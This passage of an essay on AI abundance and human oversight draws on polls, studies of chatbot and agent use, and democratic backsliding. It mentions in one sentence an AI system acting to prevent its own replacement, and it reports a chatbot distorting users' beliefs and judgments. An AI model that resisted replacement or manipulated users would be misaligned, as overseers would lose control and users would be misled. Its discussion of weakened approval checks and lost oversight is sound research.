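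Google DeepMind has also published *Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper that used AI agents to assess 24 policies and recommends a phased approach based on a negative income tax, a payment to people with low earnings that shrinks as they earn more. For instance, if the guarantee were $1,500 a month and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone earning $1,000 a month would receive another $1,000, and someone earning $3,000 would receive nothing.

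An unconditional payment strongly protects against poverty but does not directly give anyone a say over AI. It might do so indirectly, if financial security made people more willing to challenge their employers and governments. Critics of basic income expect it to make people less willing.

### Whether a basic income would keep people quiet

Bélisle-Pipon (2025), in *AI, universal basic income, and power*, argues that AI leaders promote basic income to win public acceptance for putting AI everywhere. In this account, the payments protect the companies from a backlash over lost jobs and make their owners look benevolent, while everyone else becomes a passive recipient. Bélisle-Pipon uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic violence, which is domination that works because the people subject to it have come to see it as natural. People who thought a monthly payment was the most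 they could hope for would not ask why a few companies owned the technology.

Conservatives have a different version of this worry. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in the article on dependence that basic income would make people dependent and restrict their opportunities. It is concerned with work and self-reliance, while Bélisle-Pipon is concerned with who holds power, but both expect the payments to make people more passive.

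The companies plausibly want calm. Knight, writing for a network that supports basic income, says that AI leaders see it as a way to provide political stability as well as customers. But benefits meant to keep people quiet may not do so, and Bélisle-Pipon offers little evidence that recipients become passive.

An experiment that Altman helped to fund provides some evidence. From 2020 to 2023, OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month and a comparison group $50 a month. Bélisle-Pipon cites it as a disappointment because the money helped with rent and groceries but did not significantly improve people's jobs, education or health. Broockman and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* and found little effect on political participation or on most political views.

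Three years of extra money therefore do not seem to have made people noticeably quieter or more active, which counts against the simplest form of the critique. The result is weaker evidence about a world where everyone receives money permanently and few people have jobs, because the participants knew the payments would end and most of their neighbours received nothing. The money also came from a research project, so participants had no reason to thank or fear a government for it.

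In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu objects that basic income compensates people after a company has decided to replace them, but leaves such decisions with the company. This objection would hold even if recipients remained politically active. Shops, for example, chose to introduce self-checkout tills to cut labour costs by shifting work to customers. Liu argues that firms may automate more aggressively if they know the state will support the people they dismiss. Liu would give workers a say beforehand, through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining.

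Supporters of basic income reply that money with no conditions makes people harder to control. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a public statement with more than 1,000 signatures, says a permanent income for everyone would give people "the power to say no" to bad wages, unsafe work and abusive relationships. Its signers promise to put some of their AI earnings towards such payments.

A worker with bills of $2,500 a month and savings of $5,000 can go on strike for two months. A basic income of $1,500 a month would extend that to five months, and the employer would have to take a strike more seriously. Someone could also report a dangerous AI system at work, or spend a year campaigning for a law against it, with less fear of not being able to pay the rent.

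The reply is especially strong against old-fashioned patronage. Hungarian villagers who needed a public-works job had reason to fear the mayor who handed it out, and a payment the mayor couldn't withhold would have left them freer to vote as they wished. Unconditional benefits have the opposite effect from the PRI's, because they reduce the number of people who can punish a vote.

Basic income gives workers less leverage against a company that no longer needs them. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who was about to replace the strikers with software, however long their savings last. Basic income also shifts people's dependence from employers to the government that pays it, which Duvenaud sees as a danger for anyone without wages to fall back on.

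A secure income would therefore help people most while employers still need them, when they could use it to bargain for voting shares or a legal power to stop an AI system. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI companies probably can't settle these terms in advance, because the people affected by a change usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful, and the public hasn't yet decided what it wants from AI. Oman's rulers built schools only after a rebellion frightened them. If this pattern holds, a company that offers money early may avoid the harder demands people would have made later, even if the money comes with no conditions.

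## What people accept from AI now

Americans are using AI more, but most want it to develop more slowly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21 per cent of adults used AI every day in their personal lives in November 2025, up from 14 per cent that April. The share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 per cent, and daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent over the same months. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots every day by February 2026.

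In late September 2026, NORC and the Associated Press surveyed 2,140 adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

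In a September Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026) cites this result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, which compares five surveys with random samples. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the wording made a large difference. When Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited, or equally both, only 9 per cent were more excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 per cent said more good.

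*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of the 37 countries Gallup and Microsoft surveyed: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Several other rich Western countries, including Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, ranked near the top for worry. Elsewhere, people's feelings about AI generally improved as more of them used it. The pattern of using AI while disliking it is therefore mostly Western, and American polls may be a poor guide to how people in Asia or Latin America would respond to AI abundance.

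### Answers that cost nothing

People can tell a pollster that human control is important without giving anything up. They can also say that economic growth is important, as most people in the Associated Press poll did. Like the rankings in Mortenson and Nisbet's experiment, such answers may be a poor guide to what people would choose.

Some polls do include a trade-off. In a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. This is better evidence than answers to a question with no trade-off, but most people already think AI is developing too fast, so they may see slower progress as a benefit. A more revealing question would include a price, such as the $1,000 a year (about $83 a month) that the audit law in the earlier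 example costs each household. Someone who wants strict rules in general might refuse to pay that, even if the rules would save the household more than they cost.

People may also doubt that the rules would work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Yet in a Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. A person can reasonably hold both views, but together they make support for oversight fragile, because people who expect checks to fail have little reason to give anything up for them.

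It isn't clear whom these people would vote for, either. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. A majority can want regulation for years without changing anything if it sees no party offering it.

### Users and non-users

If AI's benefits bought tolerance, the people who use it most should be the least worried. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, frequent users did tend to trust AI more and feel more positive about it. Similarly, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) found that 47 per cent of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62 per cent of those who had seen others use it but had never used it themselves.

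Gallup's researchers don't know whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are readier to use it. They also measured trust only by asking whether AI gives accurate information. Someone can trust a chatbot's answers and still want auditors to inspect the company that runs it.

Changes over time provide a rough check. Suppose half the population uses AI, and 40 per cent of users and 60 per cent of non-users are worried about it, so 50 per cent of the population is worried overall. If the share of users rises to 70 per cent, and using AI gives the new users the same views as the old ones, the worried share should fall to 46 per cent.

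Concern about AI has not fallen in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in 2026. Use of AI grew a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Either using AI doesn't reassure people much, or bad news about AI has cancelled out the reassurance.

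Other polls show opinion getting worse. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Nearly half of adults under 30 said so, even though young adults have led in using AI. But attitudes in the same survey had been improving for two years before that while use was also growing, according to Gallup (2026), so use can't explain both the improvement and the reversal.

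Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, points out that familiarity with AI and hostility toward it have grown together. Both can rise in a country without one causing the other, so the trend doesn't justify the headline's causal claim. Frequent users also still tend to be less hostile than people who have never tried AI.

### Customers as political allies

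Using a service can affect politics even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the company. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen made this argument about companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). Large companies usually influence governments by lobbying or threatening to invest elsewhere, but Culpepper and Thelen argue that platform companies also have the tacit allegiance of their customers. Millions of people rely on a platform every day and would be annoyed with any politician who took it away or made it worse. Politicians can foresee this annoyance and avoid causing it, so customers can have influence without organising.

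Culpepper and Thelen think this protection depends on people responding as consumers, who want the service to be cheap and convenient. But a scandal over privacy or elections can lead the same people to respond as citizens, and they may then support rules that make the service less convenient.

Uber's history in New York fits both halves of the argument. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing companies. Uber began showing New Yorkers in its app the long waits it said the limit would cause, and the city shelved the plan. The city council passed a limit three years later, after several drivers had killed themselves and traffic had become a bigger political issue. New Yorkers still relied on Uber, but the public debate was no longer only about waiting times.

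The video app TikTok tried something similar in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to force its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. The app urged users to call their representatives, and so many did that they overwhelmed some offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and it became law the following month. Members of Congress had been treating TikTok as a threat to national security, and the calls seem to have confirmed their fears. Yet few politicians wanted to be responsible for taking the app away from its users. When the ban took effect in January 2025, the app was unavailable for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly put off enforcing the law.

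These are only two cases, and other things influenced both of them, but they suggest that AI companies could resist regulation if their customers would miss the service, even if the companies were unpopular. Semafor reports that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. A law requiring auditors to inspect a chatbot every year would probably provoke few of those customers, but one that made the chatbot withhold answers to medical questions until a doctor had reviewed them would affect customers within hours, and the company could tell each of them which politicians to blame.

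So a campaign against a particular form of human control can succeed even when eight in ten people tell a poll that they want human control. The respondents may never have had to choose between a rule and a service they already use.

### Conversations that users like

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

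They looked for a personal kind of disempowerment, in which someone comes to believe something false, makes a moral judgement that isn't really their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is a person who values a local forest but has no time to write to the authorities about a plan to clear it. The person asks an AI system to write the comment, and the authorities receive one that misstates the person's position, even though the person is still able to write comments.

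AI systems sorted the conversations by whether they could cause such harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

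Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied widely by subject. Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations, users asked Claude to write dozens of romantic messages and apparently sent them almost unchanged. In others, users asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong and accepted Claude's judgment.

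Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the part of their study most relevant to what people tolerate. Interactions with at least moderate potential for harm were rated thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief.

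People seem to dislike this kind of harm when they notice it, but someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false. The high ratings are therefore better evidence that people fail to notice the loss than that they accept it. A company that trained its chatbot to win high ratings might still make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged harmful answers. The test used 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use.

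The ratings have other weaknesses. Users choose whether to give a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The study covered one company's chatbot. Between late 2024 and late 2025, potential harm became more common in the rated conversations, but this could be because different people were giving feedback or because users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

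Using AI in one's love life is also very different from giving up public oversight of AI. Someone who lets Claude write their messages hasn't accepted that a tax agency should be beyond challenge. But people exercise oversight partly by forming their own views and telling officials about them, and the study shows that some people hand this kind of work to AI and enjoy the result.

### Approving what an agent does

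AI agents, which can take actions such as editing files or sending messages, are a more direct test because users can often approve or stop each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used this control in Claude Code, an agent that writes software. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among people who had used it for 750 sessions.

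The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still supervised it, but differently. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, whereas a new user who checks every action can refuse a bad one before it happens.

This reading is plausible, but it also suits the company. Interruptions might rise because an agent working without approvals has more chances to do something worth interrupting. People who last for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The default setting requires approval for every action, and some users may have changed it simply because they never liked it. Users also interrupt only when they notice a problem, so the problems they missed aren't counted.

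Agents had less human oversight on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents with Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Still, only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, and some customers may have had further checks that Anthropic couldn't see.

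Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users accepted 97 per cent of requests to take a single action. That rate alone doesn't show that they approved carelessly, because most requests are harmless. If two requests in 100 were unwise, a perfectly careful user would accept 98 per cent.

An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests. They had less to lose in the test environment than they would with their own files. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise how poorly people did, because it published the figures to explain why an automated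 check would replace most of these requests.

Even so, the testers ended up much like the official who had four seconds for each tax assessment. They still had the power to refuse, and nobody offered to pay them to stop using it. They had a task to finish, and repetition was enough to make them stop refusing.

People objected much more often when Claude presented a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans. A plan is easier to understand than a line of code, and people can see how it would affect what they want. Similarly, an official might achieve more by reviewing one change to tax rules than by signing 500 assessments.

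Most Claude Code users write software, and they can inspect the result and stop the agent when they like. They let the agent act without their approval but keep much of their practical control. A household can't stop its tax agency's system in a comparable way, so the study can't show whether people would be comfortable giving up approval if they couldn't interrupt the system.

### Data centres and the price of electricity

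Americans have resisted AI data centres much more strongly. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes how opposition to new data centres spread across the country and across party lines in the summer of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, both called for a halt to construction.

A data centre is easier to oppose than an AI system because it has a fixed location and needs planning permission, and its neighbours can attend the meeting where officials decide. It also offers them few local benefits, since a chatbot works just as well when its computers are 1,000 miles away.

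Americans are less willing to accept a local data centre if it raises their energy bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent of Americans would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it. Support fell by more than a third, to 23 per cent, if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29 per cent of people, compared with 21 per cent for job losses.

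This sensitivity to small, visible costs could also reduce support for human oversight. If a $5 rise can turn people against a data centre, a $5 charge for auditing AI might turn some of them against the audits. The comparison is imperfect, because many people want audits and few want a data centre next door. But the data centre responses show how much answers can change when a poll question mentions even a small sum.

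Lower bills or local payments might not win over opponents of data centres. Third Way, an American think tank, argues that this opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and distrust of government. Byrne, a British member of parliament, accepts this but thinks voters are also asking what they would gain, and he proposes a national fund to share the profits. If distrust is the main problem, a payment from the company may make residents more suspicious.

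Offering people compensation can make them less willing to accept a project in their community. For *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the researchers repeated the question with an offer of yearly compensation. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that people had been willing to accept the store as a civic duty, and that the money made it feel like a sale. Compensation could work better for a private company's data centre, since few people would think of accepting one as a civic duty.

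People also expect others to receive most of the gains. In a British poll from May 2026 that Byrne cites, 65 per cent thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 per cent thought society would share them fairly. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* describes a YouGov poll in which American respondents had similar expectations. People who expect the gains to go to others have little reason to accept less human oversight in exchange for them.

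### Small benefits or separate questions

People may be uneasy about AI because it hasn't yet given them enough to make them tolerant. A chatbot that helps with a letter is useful, but much less so than free medical care or a monthly payment. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that only 23 per cent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years. If so, today's unease is weak evidence of how people would react if AI had doubled household incomes.

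The other explanation is that people treat using AI and consenting to how others control it as separate decisions. A person can drive to work every day and still vote for lower speed limits, and the households in the town described earlier would have voted against the services they signed up for. Pew's figures also fit this explanation, because about 40 per cent of people expected a negative effect on society, compared with 31 per cent who expected one on their own lives.

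Hopes of large gains from AI don't seem to remove people's worries about it. In September 2026, many people both expected large benefits and were worried, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that in the Annenberg survey, even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

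That figure supports the idea that use and consent are separate, since so many enthusiasts still want more oversight. But it is 22 points lower than for all adults. If enthusiasm causes the difference and abundance made everyone this enthusiastic, support for more regulation would fall from almost two-thirds to less than half. Enthusiasm may not be the cause, though, because people who see little risk in AI have less reason to want it regulated and more reason to expect good results.

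The evidence so far supports the second explanation, but only for benefits as large as today's. AI use in the United States has grown for years without making people more content with AI. Nobody has yet measured opinion among people who owe most of their income to AI.

If the second explanation is right, and people use AI without consenting to how others control it, their use will keep growing whatever they tell pollsters. They may come to depend on systems they would have voted to restrict, and tolerate them without ever having approved of them.

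Later data could help separate the two explanations, especially if researchers followed the same people for several years:

| What happens | If the benefits have been too small | If use and consent are separate |
|---|---|---|
| The same people gain much more from AI than before | They want less regulation than they used to | They want about as much as they used to |
| Researchers give a valuable AI service to people chosen at random | They will pay less for oversight than people without the service | Both groups will pay about the same |
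| A safety law makes a popular chatbot slower | The people who gain most from the chatbot turn against the law | Many of them still support the law |

A randomized experiment would be the easiest to interpret, because the people who received the AI service would otherwise be similar to those who didn't. A year of free medical advice and tax help might be enough to show an effect. Researchers could then give everyone in both groups $50 and let them keep it or donate part of it to an organization that audits AI systems, which would measure their willingness to pay for oversight rather than their stated support. But a year is too short to reproduce the dependence of a family whose local clinic closed a decade ago, so the experiment would need to continue after some participants had stopped using their doctor or accountant.

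## Whether lost oversight could be regained

Families that have replaced their doctor and accountant with AI may later want people to be able to overrule it. If they could still restore that oversight, a decade of being content without it would do limited damage. No country has yet lost and regained oversight of its AI systems, but many have lost and regained democracy, and political scientists have counted how often this happens.

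### How often countries recover

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute scores countries from 0 to 1 each year on free elections, free speech and related rights. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used these scores to find turnarounds, in which a substantial decline in democracy is followed within five years by the start of a substantial recovery. They found 204 completed declines between 1900 and 2022, of which 98 (48 per cent) became turnarounds. The share was 42 per cent until the mid-1990s and almost 70 per cent (32 of 46) afterwards. In 93 per cent of turnarounds, the country ended up at least roughly as democratic as before. The version published in the journal *Democratization*, which adds a year of data, puts the share of declines that became turnarounds at 52 per cent overall and 73 per cent for the last 30 years.

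These rates probably overstate the chance of regaining lost oversight of AI. They include recoveries from coups and wartime occupation, such as Denmark's in the 1940s, and more than half of the turnarounds began in countries that were already autocracies. Nord and colleagues also left out 40 declines that were still under way in 2022, since nobody knew how they would end. If none of those declines ever reverses, the recent share will fall from almost 70 per cent to 37 per cent. There is no sign yet of a general recovery. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and only 18 that were becoming more so.

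Many recoveries also fail. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) checked whether countries that had reversed a decline and returned to democracy then went five years without losing more than 0.05 points. About four-fifths did before 1994, but nearly 90 per cent have failed to since. The two that succeeded after 1994, Mali and Malawi, both stopped counting as democracies in the sixth year.

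The sample is small. Bianchi and colleagues count 21 such recoveries since 1994, and five of them ended in 2022, too recently to judge. The test is also strict, since a country can fail it by losing 0.06 points and still be a democracy. But two successes out of 16 is a poor record. It doesn't contradict the rising share of turnarounds, because countries may now be more likely both to reverse a decline and to lose their gains afterward.

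*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) provides the closest match to a gradual loss of AI oversight because it covers only democracies that elected governments had eroded step by step. Of 25 such countries since 1990, four had regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Six had begun to recover and then slid back, six had only recently begun to recover, and democracy was still eroding in nine. The nine included Hungary, which held an election four days after the paper was published.

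Even Sri Lanka is a doubtful success, and Bianchi and colleagues use it as a warning. Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency in 2015 to Maithripala Sirisena, who had promised to limit its power. Rajapaksa's loyalists still worked in many of the institutions that Sirisena wanted to reform. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa, and a year later Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency.

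Repair also tends to take longer than damage. In the average turnaround, democracy declined for 2.9 years and then took 6.1 years to recover, including 2.4 years in which little changed. Nord and colleagues suggest that a country can recover fairly fast from a short coup, because the people who ran its parliament and courts are still available and remember how to run them. Recovery should take longer where a government has dismantled institutions gradually and the organisations that would rebuild them have lost the capacity to do so. People would probably lose oversight of AI in this gradual way.

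### Poland and Hungary

After Poland's Law and Justice party came to power in 2015, it gave a minister the power to hire and fire the heads of public broadcasters and packed the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, with loyal judges. The party lost its majority in October 2023, though it still won more votes than any other party. Inflation had reached 18 per cent that February, and the economy barely grew that year. Anger over a near-total ban on abortion also brought many young people to the polls, so the faltering economy was only one cause of the loss.

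Donald Tusk's new government had a majority in parliament but did not control the institutions its predecessor had filled. The Tribunal obstructed the government's efforts to take politics out of the public media. When Tusk's coalition passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, tried to stop them. Tusk's supporters hoped to win the presidency in June 2025, but the candidate backed by Law and Justice won narrowly. The V-Dem Institute lists Poland among the democracies that declined without breaking down, so even a country that never became an autocracy has struggled to repair the damage. According to the institute, Poland was still becoming more democratic in March 2026.

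In Hungary, the economy seems to have mattered more. Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?* explains that Orbán's handouts became harder to afford when the economy stagnated after the pandemic. Growth was 0.4 per cent in the year before the election and unemployment reached its highest level in a decade, according to The Business Standard's *Orbán's fall*.

Political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches surveyed 2,400 Hungarians in the two weeks before the vote. In Good Authority's *The end of Viktor Orbán's 'Hungarian model'?* (2026), he reports that they were especially dissatisfied with the economy, corruption, health care and education. But he notes that the opposition's message had hardly changed since its defeats between 2014 and 2022. It now had a single popular leader, Péter Magyar, who had once belonged to Orbán's party. We can't tell from one election whether Magyar would have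 won in a boom, or a weaker candidate in the slump.

Magyar also benefited from Orbán's election rules, which favour the largest party. His party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats with 53 per cent of the vote, according to Oross and Mikola. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that this nearly reversed the 2022 result, when similar shares of the vote gave Fidesz a two-thirds majority. Tisza could therefore amend the constitution alone, unlike Tusk's coalition in Poland.

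The new government needed that power almost immediately, because President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office in 2024, refused to resign. It amended the constitution to end his term. He stepped down in July, saying he had no choice but to approve the change, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which would remove the court's president. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compared the age limit with Fidesz's attempt in 2011 to force out senior judges by lowering their retirement age, which the European Union's top court ruled unlawful. The public had five days to comment on the new amendment.

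Bianchi and colleagues describe the dilemma behind this dispute. A new government that follows due process may have to work around its predecessor's loyalists for years, while one that quickly pushes them out weakens respect for the rules it wants to restore. Poland's government stalled partly because it lacked the votes to remove its opponents. Hungary's has been criticized for using its votes to do so.

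The early results in Hungary are still fairly good. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, attributes the speed of reform to the government's majority and high public trust. Carothers judged in September, in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026), that the government was pressing ahead despite some stumbles. The laws changed quickly, but *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) warns that the government inherited a hollowed-out state with little money, in which people who can block reform remain in place.

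### What would be easier with AI

Parliament could replace an AI system at the tax agency without amending the constitution, because the system holds no office, has no term to serve out and appoints no judges. The company that sells it would object, and so might the officials who bought it, since they would have to admit a mistake, but none of them could veto a law. This assumes that the system does nothing to prevent its own replacement. A system that did would be more like a ruler who clings to office, and perhaps harder to remove.

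Parliament could also change the rules in stages without interrupting the service or the household's monthly payment. It could give inspectors access to the tax system's records one year and let officials correct whole classes of assessments the next. If the new rules worked badly at the tax agency, parliament could fix them before applying them to hospitals. Hungarians didn't have this option in April 2026, because they could only vote Fidesz out of the whole government at once.

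Competition between suppliers would help too. If five companies sell tax systems and one of them lets inspectors in, the agency can switch to that company or threaten to. But this works only if the agency keeps its data and tax rules in a form that another supplier can use. Switching would also achieve less if all five companies relied on the same underlying model.

AI might help restore some oversight, though Lazar and Cuéllar think its help to citizens would depend on states supporting open and decentralised access to the best models. An assistant might teach a new inspector in weeks how a poorly documented tax system works. But the inspector would be using one AI system to understand another, and would still need enough skill to notice a wrong explanation.

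### Skills that fade

Hungary's courts could reopen old cases because the country still had lawyers who knew how a court should work. After 20 years of AI-run medicine and tax collection, there might be few people left who could do the work or check it.

Doctors' skills may start to fade within months of their starting to use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced software to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, even though the doctors were experienced and had used the software for only a short time. The study was not a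 randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Some skills last better without practice than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 747 with less and less automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Overseeing AI depends much more on this kind of thinking than on manual skill.

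People may also not realise what they have forgotten. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied on software for years. Neither they nor their managers acknowledged that their skills were eroding, and the loss came to light only when the firm stopped using the software. A tax agency that had never tried to work without its AI system could similarly overestimate its staff's skills.

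In all three cases, people had learned the skill before they began to lose it, so practice could probably bring much of it back. Airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. A skill that nobody had learned would be harder to recover. Suppose a tax agency has 1,000 expert assessors, evenly spread over 35-year careers, and stops hiring when it buys an AI system. About 29 retire each year, so fewer than 430 remain after 20 years and none after 35. A government that decided to rebuild in year 20 could ask the remaining assessors to teach, but by year 35 it would have to start from manuals or from the AI system itself.

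Sahoo argues that governments wouldn't rebuild oversight even if they could, because training experts would compete for money with urgent crises and with AI systems that already do the job. Sahoo proposes protecting some inefficiency. Only a supermajority could change certain institutions' budgets, and people would have to make some important decisions themselves to keep their judgment from fading. Evidence from doctors and pilots supports the claim that unused skills fade. It doesn't show that governments would refuse to pay to restore those skills, and governments already pay for armies they hope never to use.

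### Other obstacles that Hungary didn't face

AI systems might come to depend on each other. A tax agency's system could take its figures from banks and employers' payroll systems, and a health insurer could use the tax agency's results to set premiums. Five such systems could have up to 10 connections between pairs, and 20 could have up to 190. An agency that replaced one system would have to test every connection to it, and a mistake could stop payments elsewhere.

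Old software already causes a milder version of this problem. In April 2020, when the pandemic put huge numbers of Americans out of work, the governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. The state's unemployment system still ran on it, and few programmers had learned it since. New Jersey still had the legal power to change the system but was short of people who could do so quickly.

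Pressure from abroad would also work differently for AI oversight. The European Union was withholding about €16 billion from Hungary over breaches of the rule of law, according to Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026), so the new government had a financial reason to repair its institutions quickly. A country that restored strict oversight of AI might instead lose business to rivals that hadn't. A country with a large market could partly reverse this by refusing to buy from companies whose systems its inspectors can't check, but its own exporters would still face less regulated competitors elsewhere.

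AI abundance might also continue without the kind of slump that hurt Orbán. Voters whose incomes rise every year would have less reason to replace the government. But a downturn wouldn't necessarily help, since it could make families more cautious and leave the government with less money to restore oversight. A serious AI failure might do more than a recession to change people's minds, because it would make them doubt the systems themselves.

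People who want oversight back could also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Somer and McCoy describe how Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote in 2010. Most strengthened rights that reformers wanted, but a few made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy voted yes under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes", while others warned that the damage could be permanent. In Venezuela, the opposition alternated between boycotts and elections for about 15 years before it united behind joint candidates. A law that improved an AI medical service but ended its yearly audit could easily split people as the Turkish vote did.

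### When repair takes longer than a term in office

Even if repair is possible, it may cost too much for any one government to attempt. Take the household from the earlier example, for which oversight is worth $4,600 a year after paying for the checks. Suppose oversight has lapsed and restoring it has a one-off cost, which covers training inspectors, rebuilding a backup system and testing the connections. The time this takes to pay for itself is

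one-off cost ÷ $4,600 a year.

If the government acts early and the cost is $10,000 per household, restoring oversight pays for itself in about two years. If dependence on AI has raised the cost to $60,000, that takes about 13 years. Most governments face an election every four or five years. To pay for itself within a four-year term, restoring oversight would have to cost no more than $18,400 per household.

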